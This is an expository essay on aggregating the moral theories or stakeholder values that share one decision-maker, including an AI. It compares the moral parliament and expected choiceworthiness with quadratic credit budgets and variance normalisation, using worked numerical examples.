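# Quadratic voting and vote budgets among value systems that share one decision-maker

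## Several value systems, one agent and many decisions

Quadratic voting is a method for deciding many issues in a group whose members care about different ones. Each voter receives a fixed budget of voice credits, which can be used only for votes, and each additional vote on the same issue takes more credits than the last. A voter who cares mainly about one issue can spend more credits on it and have less influence on the rest. The voters are normally people, but they could also be value systems that share a single decision-maker.

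A value system here is a moral theory, or one party's set of values, that helps determine what one agent does. Several value systems can share an agent when one person is morally uncertain. For example, someone may think that utilitarianism, which says the best act is the one that produces the most welfare, is probably right, but still give some credence to a theory that forbids certain acts whatever good they do. That person has to act despite the uncertainty. Value systems can also share an agent by agreement, when parties who want different things settle for one powerful AI that acts for all of them. John (2025) recommends something like this in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, partly because giving everyone a say keeps any single mistaken moral theory from controlling everything.

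Each value system has a weight, which is its intended share of influence. Under moral uncertainty, the weight is the agent's credence in the theory. When several parties share an AI, it is the share they agreed on. In both cases, saying that a theory "votes" or "cares" is shorthand. The theory ranks outcomes, and some procedure works out which votes would best serve that ranking.

### Kira's dinner

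*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) introduces the problem with a small case. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% credence to Human Welfare, a utilitarianism that counts only people, and 30% to Vertebrate Welfare, which also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. She gives another 10% to Animal Welfare, which counts pigs and clams alike, and the last 20% to No Pork, a flat rule against eating pork.

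If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie, although 60% of her credence lies with theories under which that is wrong. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork both allow. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake, which is only a slightly nicer evening under Human Welfare but the slaughter of creatures that matter morally under Animal Welfare.

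Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes into account how strongly each theory favours an option, which is the option's choiceworthiness under that theory. For each option, Kira multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the products. She then takes the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord give only verdicts of permissible or impermissible, so the figures below are illustrative, with curry set at zero for every theory.

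| Option | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −10.8 |
| Linguine with clams | 2 | 2 | −20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Curry wins, and Newberry and Ord think the method would plausibly give the same answer. Halving every figure in the Animal Welfare column changes neither the theory's ranking of the dishes nor the relative sizes of the differences between them, but it raises the linguine to +0.4, so Kira eats clams. To know which version of the column is right, she would need an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake for one theory with how much is at stake for another. No method for making such comparisons is widely accepted, and philosophers dispute whether they are possible even in principle.

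Expected choiceworthiness has a second difficulty, which philosophers call fanaticism. A theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others even when the agent thinks it almost certainly false. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to act under moral uncertainty, gives the example of a view that cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. If that view has a credence of one in a thousand and a stake of a million units, it contributes a thousand units to the sum, while the totals in Kira's table are about eleven or less.

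### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a method he had been working on with Toby Ord that avoids the need for a common scale. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. While bargaining, the delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will pick the winner, so a bare majority cannot simply ignore everyone else. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and left many of the rules open.

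The parliament is attractive because delegates for a theory with little credence can still win on the issues that matter most to them by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, an agent assigns 10% credence to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism. The parliament mostly votes for the agent's own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates win some concessions, so the agent perhaps donates part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise lives selfishly. This doesn't require comparing a unit of egoist value with a unit of utilitarian value. A theory also gets no extra seats for having immense stakes, which greatly reduces the risk of fanaticism.

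In Kira's parliament of a hundred, the seats divide 40, 30, 10 and 20. Newberry and Ord expect curry to win here too. Sixty delegates are firmly against the pie, the ten from Animal Welfare are firmly against the clams as well, and nobody strongly objects to curry. But this result depends largely on bargaining. Curry would lose if the delegates simply voted for their favourites, because it is a first choice, or tied for one, only for Animal Welfare and No Pork, which hold 30 seats between them.

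### What seats leave out

A theory's number of seats depends only on its weight. Intensity, meaning how much a given issue matters on a value system's own scale, can affect the result only through the deals that delegates make.

A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, described a case with only one decision. One theory holds that option A is vastly worse than option B, while another, very slightly more probable, holds that A is a tiny bit better. If the theories get 49 and 51 delegates respectively, A wins. The 49 delegates would make almost any concession to stop this, but there is no other issue on which they could make one. The commenter thought this outcome "pretty terrible" and did not think the case could be dismissed, since a person may well face one important decision on their deathbed.

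Others in the thread suggested fixing this by having the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or by having the chamber debate dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that the desperate minority always had something to trade. I think both suggestions imply that a parliament measures intensity only when there are other issues to trade.

The same weakness appears in a case about AI. Participants in two workshops in Boston considered an AI whose values come from several value systems under a voting-like rule. The AI is about to build a more powerful successor, and one proposal is to have the successor represent only some of the original value systems. All the systems that would keep their place favour the proposal, and the rest oppose it. If the favoured systems hold most of the seats, the others permanently lose their representation. According to *Polymath-style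 attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, none of the voting systems that the participants tried reliably prevented this.

### Separate votes or one enormous vote

Having more issues does not help if the parliament votes on them one at a time. Suppose three value systems of equal weight face three proposals. Each proposal would benefit two of the systems by 1 unit on their own scales and harm the third by 5 on its own scale, with a different system losing each time. All three proposals pass by two to one, and every system finishes at 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Had all three failed, every system would have finished at 0. Each system prefers that outcome by its own standards, so we can see that something has gone wrong without making any intertheoretic comparison.

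Newberry and Ord state the general problem as a dilemma. A parliament that treats narrow decisions separately cannot account for trades in which a theory's delegates should concede an early issue, where the theory's stakes are low, in exchange for a later one where they are high. It can therefore choose a sequence of decisions that is worse by every theory's standards than another available sequence. The fault shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions together, and disappears if the delegates settle everything in one omnibus vote. But that vote would be too complex to hold, since twenty yes-or-no issues already produce 1,048,576 possible packages, and a thorough agent would have to foresee every choice of its life.

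Newberry and Ord connect the dilemma to Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the agent's judgement cycles as the available options change. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as very nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They advise convening the parliament for decisions that intuitively seem to call for it, which is sensible but doesn't resolve the dilemma.

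### A budget of votes

In the same paper, Newberry and Ord also observe that if several decisions come before the parliament together, delegates can spend as much or as little of their "negotiating capital" on each as they see fit. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly wondered about a currency that all delegates would value about equally. A vote budget makes this capital countable by giving each value system a fixed number of voice credits for a whole series of issues. Each issue still gets its own vote, so nobody has to compare a million packages, but credits spent on one issue can't be used on later ones.

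The remaining choice is how to price votes. Under the quadratic price, *v* votes on an issue, for or against, cost *v*² credits, as defined in the EA Forum's *Quadratic voting*. Under the linear price, familiar from cumulative voting, *v* votes cost *v* credits.

| Votes on one issue | Cost at the quadratic price | Cost of the last vote | Cost at the linear price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
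| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) states the same rule in reverse. A voter who puts *c* credits on an issue gets √*c* votes on it, and the mechanism adds up the square roots.

Suppose each of the three systems in the earlier example has 27 credits. Each spends 25 of them on 5 votes against the proposal that would hurt it, and 1 credit on a vote for each of the other two proposals. Every proposal then gets 5 votes against and 2 in favour, so all three fail. The systems reach the outcome they all prefer without making a deal, and without anyone considering the three proposals as a package. A linear price with budgets of 7 credits would give the same result, so the example supports budgets in general. The argument for squaring the price depends on what a voter gains from each further vote. The example also assumes that the systems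 vote truthfully, meaning in proportion to the real intensity of their preferences, whatever they expect the others to do.

Ordinary quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget, so the scheme also needs a way to account for the value systems' weights. A designer can give a weightier system more credits, or keep budgets equal and multiply each system's votes by its weight. These rules differ because four times the credits buy only twice the votes.

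### Vote budgets in AI systems

Language models already use vote budgets to choose among answers. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), models score one another's proposed solutions out of a budget of 100, and the system takes the square roots of the scores so that a model gains less from giving all its points to one proposal. *MALLM* (2025), a framework for running several language-model agents together, includes a procedure in which each agent distributes 10 points among the candidate solutions. The agents in these systems share a task and disagree about which solution is right. I have found no design from 2025 or 2026 that gives vote budgets to the merged or plural values of a single AI.

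The philosophical literature contains a closer proposal. *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht 2023) gives every moral theory the same fixed sum of votes to distribute over the options in a choice. Each vote in effect uses up the same amount of the sum, however many votes a theory gives to one option. This is meant to give theories an equal say while still reflecting when one option matters much more than another under a theory. However, the sum applies to one choice at a time, so a theory cannot save votes from a minor decision for an important one. Rethink Priorities' survey of voting methods does not include quadratic voting.

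The closest published design is Nash voting, from Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in which moral theories inside one artificial agent vote on its actions. (Nash voting is distinct from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide the gains from an agreement.) Each theory has its own neural network, which learns by trial and error to cast the votes that maximize choiceworthiness by that theory's standard. At every time step, each network votes for or against each available action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the cost of the votes from each theory's budget, which starts out equal for all theories and has to last the whole episode. If a network tries to overspend, the program scales its votes down to what is left in the budget, and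 that theory can't influence any later actions in the episode.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried this on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can harm one bystander to save several people. They used one network for utilitarianism and one for a duty-based theory, and tested both the quadratic and linear voting rules. Specialists in voting mechanisms generally consider the quadratic rule superior, but the linear rule gave significantly more stable results in their implementation, so they used it for all the main experiments. In the three experiments where the quadratic rule led to different behaviour, training was highly unstable.

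## The case for quadratic credit budgets

Economists developed quadratic pricing to fix a flaw in majority rule, which counts the voters on each side but ignores how much they care. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a community voting on a park. Ten thousand people value the park at $100 each, and 11,000 people would each pay $2 to avoid it. The park loses, although it would bring its supporters $1,000,000 and cost its opponents only $22,000. Supermajority rules and constitutional rights give minorities some protection, but Posner and Weyl argue that they leave a minority with either too little power or a veto, because they don't adjust the minority's power to how much it cares about each decision. A moral parliament has the same problem whenever its delegates have nothing to trade, because their votes then don't reflect how much they care.

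A designer can't find out how much people care just by asking them, because they lose nothing by exaggerating. Someone who would pay $10 for a park might as well say $100. Voters therefore have to give something up for extra influence, and the amount has to be set so that they reveal how much they care.

### Buying votes with money

The obvious scheme, selling votes at a fixed price, can approve projects that do more harm than good. Posner and Weyl consider votes priced at $1 and two members of a large population: Pro, who would gain $1,000 from a project, and Con, who would lose $50. Each expects one more vote to shift the chance of approval by one percentage point, so a vote is worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con. Pro keeps buying until another vote would barely improve her chances. Con buys none, since a vote costs twice what it is worth to him. If there were twenty-one people like Con,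 they would lose $1,050 in total, more than Pro's $1,000 gain, but the project would still pass because none of them would buy votes.

The quadratic price brings Con back into the vote, because the first small fraction of a vote is nearly free. A voter who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* per vote for a little more. Write *u* for the voter's intensity, here the amount she would pay to win rather than lose, and *p* for the pivotal chance. An extra vote is worth *p* times *u* to her, so she keeps buying until

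2*v* = *pu*, which gives *v* = *pu*/2.

If a vote has a 1% chance of being pivotal, Pro buys 5 votes for $25. Each Con buys a quarter of a vote for about six cents. Twenty Cons cancel Pro's votes, and twenty-one outvote her by 5.25 to 5, so the harmful project fails.

The designer doesn't need to know how strongly anyone cares, or even the pivotal chance *p*. If *p* were half as large, everyone would buy half as many votes and the same side would win. As long as all voters have the same *p*, the vote total is *p*/2 times the sum of their values, so it is positive exactly when that sum is. In the park vote, the supporters would win by about 45 to 1. Posner and Weyl would then return the money to the voters in equal shares, so that people who care only slightly get back at least what they paid, even if they lose.

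### Why the square and no other power

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, call a price for votes robustly optimal if the side with the greater total value wins whatever the number of voters, their values and their shared chance of being pivotal. They prove that a price is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic.

If the price of *v* votes is *v*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 1, the marginal price is *av*ᵃ⁻¹. A voter who buys votes until the marginal price equals *pu* ends up with votes in proportion to *u* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). Votes are therefore proportional to *u* only when *a* is 2. At a lower *a*, intense voters get more influence than their intensity warrants, and at a higher *a* they get less. The table applies three prices to two proposals. In the first, a supporter with intensity 9 faces four opponents with intensity 1 each, so the proposal should pass. In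 the second, the same supporter faces three opponents with intensity 4 each, so the proposal should fail.

| Price of *v* votes | Votes in proportion to | 9 against 1, 1, 1, 1 (should pass) | 9 against 4, 4, 4 (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | *u*² | 81 to 4, passes | 81 to 48, passes |
| *v*² | *u* | 9 to 4, passes | 9 to 12, fails |
| *v*³ | √*u* | 3 to 4, fails | 3 to 6, fails |

As *a* falls towards 1, the price approaches a flat $1 per vote and the voter with the most intense preference becomes a dictator. As *a* grows without limit, everyone buys one vote, which is ordinary majority rule. Lalley and Weyl present the quadratic price as the best point between these extremes.

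The quadratic rule can also be derived from the harm that a vote does to other people. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) connects the rule with William Vickrey's work on auctions and with the principle that people choose efficiently when they bear the costs they impose on others. Suppose a voter adds a weight of *x* to one side. This changes the result only if everyone else leaned the other way overall by less than *x*, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to *x*. If the result does change, the others lose between 0 and *x*, or about *x*/2 on average. Multiplying the chance by the average loss gives an expected harm proportional to *x*², so a quadratic price charges voters in proportion to the harm they are expected to cause.

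### What the efficiency theorem covers

The argument so far assumes that all voters have the same chance of being pivotal. In an actual election, each voter has to estimate this chance from how the others are likely to vote, while the others do the same. Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse this as a game in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* and prove that quadratic pricing wastes almost none of the value at stake when the electorate is large enough.

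The theorem has fairly specific conditions:

- *N* voters choose between two options, and anyone can buy *v* votes for *v*² dollars.
- Each voter's value is an independent random draw from one distribution, which has a smooth density and definite upper and lower limits. Everyone knows the distribution, but only the voter knows the value drawn.
- The outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other within a narrow band around a tie. Lalley and Weyl adopt this smoothing mainly for mathematical convenience.
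- Voters maximise their expected gain minus what they pay, and they are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing their purchase while the others kept to their plans.

Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency from 0, if the group always picks the option with the greater total value, to 1, if it always picks the other. In every equilibrium where voters with the same value buy the same number of votes, expected inefficiency tends to 0 as the number of voters, *N*, grows.

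The proof is difficult because voters' chances of being pivotal are not exactly equal. If the values in the population average zero, votes are very nearly proportional to values, and the number each person buys shrinks with the fourth root of *N*, so voters in an electorate sixteen times as large buy half as many votes each. If the values do not average zero, a typical voter buys far fewer, on the order of 1/*N*. The vote total is then just high enough that hardly anyone on the losing side would find it worthwhile to overturn the result alone. A voter with an extreme value may still do so when the band around a tie is narrow, but the chance that the electorate contains such a voter is only of order 1/*N*, so the expected loss vanishes in this case too.

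Lalley and Weyl's 2018 article also cites numerical work on smaller populations, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the achievable welfare, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it. Posner and Weyl estimate that results are almost always efficient with at least a few dozen voters. One agent may have only three or four value systems, and these may have enough information about one another's values for their chances of changing the outcome to differ widely.

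### From money to credits

A moral theory has no money, so a quadratic vote among theories has to use credits. In 1977, Groves and Ledyard suggested using quadratic pricing, in money, to set the level of a public good when everyone's preferences are known. In a working paper two years later, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced the money with points.

In the Hylland–Zeckhauser procedure, as Tideman and Plassmann describe it, a government proposes amounts of several public goods and gives every citizen the same number of points for pushing those amounts up or down. The size of a push is the square root of the points behind it. A citizen with 100 points might put 64 behind more parks and 36 behind fewer roads, which moves parks up by 8 units and roads down by 6. The government adds up everyone's pushes, announces the revised amounts and asks again, until the pushes cancel out. Under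 ordinary point voting, influence grows in proportion to points, and Dennis Mueller explained in 1973 why voters then tend to put all their points on a single issue.

Weyl (2013), in *Quadratic Vote Buying*, applied the idea to decisions between two options and reintroduced money. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently developed a similar scheme, but theirs requires the government to know how widely the voters' values are spread. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extended the money version to choices among several alternatives, for voters who can pay only limited amounts.

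The obvious objection to buying votes is that rich people can afford more of them. In *Quadratic Election Law*, Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016) considered quadratic voting an awkward fit with American law and political traditions, and looked for modified versions that would be acceptable. One version gives all voters the same number of credits to divide among a series of referendums. This removes the influence of wealth. Credits, unlike money, have no use outside the votes, so a voter who spends them on one issue gives up only influence on the others. A credit budget therefore needs several issues. With only one yes-or-no question, every value system would spend its whole budget on it, and the outcome would be the same as if each had cast a single vote.

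### How a value system would spend its budget

Suppose a value system has *B* credits to use across several issues. On issue *k*, let *u*ₖ be how strongly it wants the proposal to pass, with a negative value if it wants the proposal to fail, and let *v*ₖ be the votes it casts, with a negative value for votes against. If *p*ₖ is the pivotal chance (the chance that one more vote changes the outcome), the system's best ballot maximises the sum of *p*ₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖ while keeping the sum of *v*ₖ² at or below *B*.

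At the best ballot, the last credit has to bring the same expected gain on every issue, since otherwise the system could improve its position by moving a credit. One more vote on issue *k* brings *p*ₖ*u*ₖ and costs 2*v*ₖ credits, so the ratio of the two must be some constant μ. That gives *v*ₖ = *p*ₖ*u*ₖ/(2μ), which has the same form as the solution with money, except that μ now measures how much the system could gain with one more credit. Choosing μ so that the ballot uses the whole budget gives

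*v*ₖ = √*B* × *p*ₖ*u*ₖ / ‖*pu*‖,

where ‖*pu*‖ is the length of the list of products *p*ₖ*u*ₖ, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. If the pivotal chance is the same on every issue, it cancels, and the system casts truthful votes.

For example, a system might have 100 credits and two issues, with intensities of 4 and 3. The intensity vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the system casts 10 × 4/5 = 8 votes on the first issue and 10 × 3/5 = 6 on the second. These votes use 64 and 36 credits, the same division as in the parks and roads example.

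Under a linear price, the system would maximise the same sum, but with the total number of votes limited to *B*. Each credit spent on an issue then adds the same expected gain, however many credits are already there, so the best ballot puts all 100 credits on the issue with an intensity of 4. The ballot would be the same if the other intensity were 3.99 or 0, so it shows only which issue matters most to the system.

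### The formal definition

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal definition of a budgeted quadratic vote with several possible outcomes. Each voter casts a whole number of votes for or against each outcome, and the squares of those numbers can add up to at most *B*. Someone who casts 4, −3 and 1 therefore needs a budget of at least 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. The outcome with the highest total wins, and a random draw settles ties. A voter's utility is the expected utility of the winning outcome, and unspent credits add nothing to it.

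The name is slightly confusing because the "issues" in this definition are rival options in a single election. The value systems face a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. Georgescu and colleagues call the version for that setting fixed-budget quadratic voting and credit the idea to Posner and Stephanopoulos. The limit on the sum of squared votes is the same, but it applies across all the referendums, and a motion passes if its votes add up to zero or more.

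Georgescu and colleagues also prove that the version with rival options has several attractive properties. For instance, adding a near-copy of an existing option doesn't change the winner if nobody changes their votes on the other options. However, a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking another option above their favourite.

Another argument for credit budgets is that the efficiency results for money carry over to them in large electorates. As the electorate grows, each voter wants to spend less and less, so eventually even a small budget is enough. This argument is weak for credits because voters hold back money for other uses, but unspent credits are worth nothing under the definition, so a voter has no reason to save them, however large the electorate. Lalley and Weyl (2018) address the problem by assuming that there are many small issues, so that a saved credit has a steady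 value for later votes, and that society regards the distribution of credits as fair enough for values measured in credits to be added up across voters. These assumptions make credits behave like money, but they also settle how one voter's stakes compare with another's.

### Three value systems and four issues

A small example shows what a quadratic budget can do without any comparison between systems. Value systems A, B and C have equal weights and 100 credits each. Each of the first three proposals is a favourite project of one system and a lesser harm to the other two, while the fourth is slightly bad for all three. The figures show each system's gain or loss, on its own scale, if a proposal passes, and a rejected proposal counts as zero. A proposal passes only if it gets more votes for than against.

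| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's intensity | 9 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| B's intensity | −3 | 9 | −3 | −1 |
| C's intensity | −3 | −3 | 9 | −1 |
| Majority vote (for–against) | 1–2, fails | 1–2, fails | 1–2, fails | 0–3, fails |
| Total of quadratic votes | +3, passes | +3, passes | +3, passes | −3, fails |

Under majority rule, all four proposals fail and every system finishes at zero. Under quadratic voting, A's truthful votes equal its intensities, because the squares of those intensities add up to 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100, exactly its budget. The same is true of B and C. The first three proposals pass and every system gains 9 − 3 − 3 = 3, so all three prefer this result to the majority's by their own standards.

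A linear budget would do equally well here. Each system would put 100 votes behind its favourite project, the first three proposals would pass unopposed, and every system would again gain 3. Now suppose the projects do more harm to the other systems and are worth a little less to their supporters, so that A's intensities are (7, −5, −5, −1), with B's and C's changed to match. The squares still add up to 100. The quadratic total on each of the first three issues is 7 − 5 − 5 = −3, so those proposals fail along with the fourth, and every system stays at zero.

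The linear ballots, however, don't change, because each system's favourite project is still its top priority. The three projects each pass by 100 votes to nil, and every system ends up with 7 − 5 − 5 = −3.

| A's intensities (B and C to match) | Majority vote | Quadratic budget | Linear budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, −3, −3, −1 | 0 each | +3 each | +3 each |
| 7, −5, −5, −1 | 0 each | 0 each | −3 each |

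The rule for ties matters in the linear case. No system spends credits on issue 4, so if a total of zero were enough for a proposal to pass, as in Georgescu and colleagues' version, issue 4 would pass too and every system would finish at −4.

The good package fails under majority rule, and the bad one passes under a linear budget. The quadratic budget gets both cases right because each system keeps enough credits to oppose what it moderately dislikes. These results assume that every system considers its vote equally likely to be decisive on all four issues. They also cover only the incentives that the two prices create. Prices can differ in other ways. For example, Ecoffet and Lehman's learning agents trained more stably with the linear price.

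### Evidence from human voters

Experiments with people support vote budgets but provide weaker evidence for the quadratic rule. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked two samples of California residents about four initiatives that campaigners were preparing for the state's 2016 ballot. They compared quadratic voting with storable votes, a system in which people also have a total budget and can cast several votes on one proposal, but each vote uses the same amount of the budget. Both systems allowed minorities to win and produced higher welfare than majority voting. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the budget itself.

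According to Lalley and Weyl's 2018 article, participants in laboratory tests of the quadratic rule didn't behave exactly as game theory predicts, but their votes were generally proportional to their values, with some noise, and the results were much closer to the best possible than those of majority rule. However, the participants were people with ordinary habits, and a program that computes the best ballot for a moral theory might behave quite differently.

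### Minorities and urgent claims

Supporters of the proposal can claim that a minority value system wins the things that matter most to it without getting a veto over everything else. Suppose one system cares about a single issue, while its opponents care equally about 25 issues, including that one. Each system has 100 credits. The single-minded system casts 10 votes on its issue, and each opponent spends 4 credits to cast 2. The minority can therefore defeat four opponents on this issue, but it ties with five and loses to six. If each system simply had one vote per issue, the minority would tie with one opponent and lose to two. At a linear price it would cast 100 votes, and opponents who spread their credits evenly would cast 4 each, so it could defeat twenty-four of them. Posner and Weyl's claim that the quadratic price protects intense minorities without causing gridlock rests on its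 giving them more power than one vote per issue would, but less than a linear price would. The minority also has no credits left for the other 24 issues.

The budget also prevents a system from gaining influence by declaring everything urgent. RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes quadratic voting, makes a similar point about opinion surveys. On the usual scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", respondents can take an extreme position on every question without giving anything up, and many do. With a budget, casting more votes on one issue leaves fewer credits for the others. If a moral theory multiplies all its intensities by a thousand, the length ‖*pu*‖ grows by the same factor, so its ballot doesn't change. A theory that regards 25 issues as equally important gets 2 votes on each, whether it considers them all catastrophic or all trivial.

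Quadratic credit budgets also limit fanaticism. In Rethink Priorities' tree-cutting example, the view with a credence of one in a thousand could cast at most 10 votes from a budget of 100 credits, however high the stakes are according to that view. If the designer keeps budgets equal and multiplies votes by credence, those 10 votes count for 0.01. A view with a credence of 50% could outvote it by spending one credit on one vote, which would count for 0.5.

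## The case for computing the weights instead of holding a vote

Credit budgets exist because people exaggerate when asked how much they care. A moral theory that one person half believes can't exaggerate. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord write in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), "Theories aren't agents." The person deciding already knows how each theory ranks the options, so on this view she doesn't need a ballot. She can read off the values, put them on a common scale by some fixed rule and add them up.

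They use the argument to defend the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate when people vote. With three options, it gives two points for a first place and one for a second. In their example, a manager called Jason is choosing between applicants A, B and C. He gives 30% credence to a theory of virtue that ranks them A, B, C, 30% to a view that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. Weighted by credence, C gets 110 points, A gets 100 and B gets 90, so the applicant the virtue theory ranks last wins. A human delegate for that theory could report the order B, A, C instead. B, the theory's second choice, would then win with 120 points. But if Jason makes the same change in his own reasoning, he only misdescribes a view he partly holds. Leicht argues similarly that the decision-maker wants an accurate combined judgement, and so has no motive to exaggerate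 on any theory's behalf.

### Values without a common unit

Knowing each theory's values isn't enough to add them together. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls a theory cardinal if it fixes the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness. Multiplying all of a cardinal theory's values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the theory unchanged.

Even where two theories agree, there may be no single exchange rate between their units. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, both hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider two patients who will each live nine more years if treated, and a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length. If both patients are 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian,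 so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate rises to about 16.5.

The alternative is normalisation, which rescales every theory's values by a fixed rule so that they can be added together. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the gap between the best and worst options across theories. This greatly favours theories that sort everything into right and wrong. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible options, one lie becomes as bad under the ban as those ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, and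 MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate that this would hold even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

### Variance voting

MacAskill's thesis had already proposed a different rule, variance voting, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord later developed in a journal article. It gives every theory's values the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. If theory *i* gives option *a* the value *W*ᵢ(*a*), and its values have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ (the square root of the variance), the rescaled value is

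*z*ᵢ(*a*) = (*W*ᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The agent multiplies each *z*ᵢ(*a*) by the credence in theory *i*, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. The table shows this calculation for Kira's dinner, using the same illustrative figures as before.

| Option | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
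| Pork pie | 1.07 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Linguine with clams | 0.27 | 0.81 | −0.71 | 0.71 | +0.42 |
| Lentil curry | −1.34 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.07 |

Halving the Animal Welfare figures no longer makes a difference, because the standard deviation halves too. But Kira now eats the clams, whereas she would have eaten curry under the original figures. Human Welfare's values ran only from 0 to 3, and the rule scales them up to count as much as values running from −20 to 0.

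MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would deny that this inflates a trivial preference. They recommend variance voting only for incomparable theories, where it is neither true nor false that more is at stake for one theory than for another. That answers the objection about comparisons between theories, but tonight's dinner can also be compared with other decisions on Human Welfare's own scale, and a rule based only on the menu discards that information. Normalising over every conceivable option would keep it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still lean towards using only the options at hand, partly because nobody could estimate the mean and spread of all conceivable options.

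Their main argument for variance is that it gives theories equal influence. Imagine that every theory starts out assigning the same value to all the options, and then gets the same amount of influence to move those values apart. If each option is an axis on a graph, a theory's values are a point, and its influence is the distance from that point to the nearest point where all the options have equal value. For *k* options, this distance is √*k* times the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

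Another argument for variance normalisation assumes complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided among the theories. In that case, a tiny increase in any theory's credence should improve the expected result by that theory's own standard, and the improvement should be the same size for every theory. Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation achieves this, provided the same scale is used to measure the improvement and to make the decision.

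Some theories only rank the options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively give these theories Borda scores and rescale the scores to the same variance as the other theories' values.

### From a quadratic budget to variance voting

Spending credit to move away from indifference already resembles spending a vote budget. Ecoffet and Lehman make the connection exact by working out what a quadratic budget does when votes must reflect a theory's real values. Their agent faces *n* situations in turn, each with *k* possible actions. For a given theory, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total expected choiceworthiness if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual compromise policy. Each theory has *nk* credits for the whole sequence. Changing the budget for all theories would only scale their votes by the same factor.

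1. The votes must be an affine copy of the values, which means that they can differ from them only by a shift and a change of scale: *V*(*s*, *a*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − β(*s*)) / α. The shift β(*s*) can vary between situations, because adding the same amount to every action doesn't change which one wins. The divisor α has to stay the same throughout.
2. At the quadratic price, the votes in situation *s* cost the sum over all actions of (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − β(*s*))² / α².
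3. Since β(*s*) affects only the cost, the best choice is the cheapest one. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives β(*s*) = μ(*s*), the mean of the theory's values in that situation.
4. A smaller α makes every vote larger, so the best α is the smallest one the budget allows. The total cost is exactly *nk* when α² equals the average, over all *n* situations, of the variance of the theory's values.

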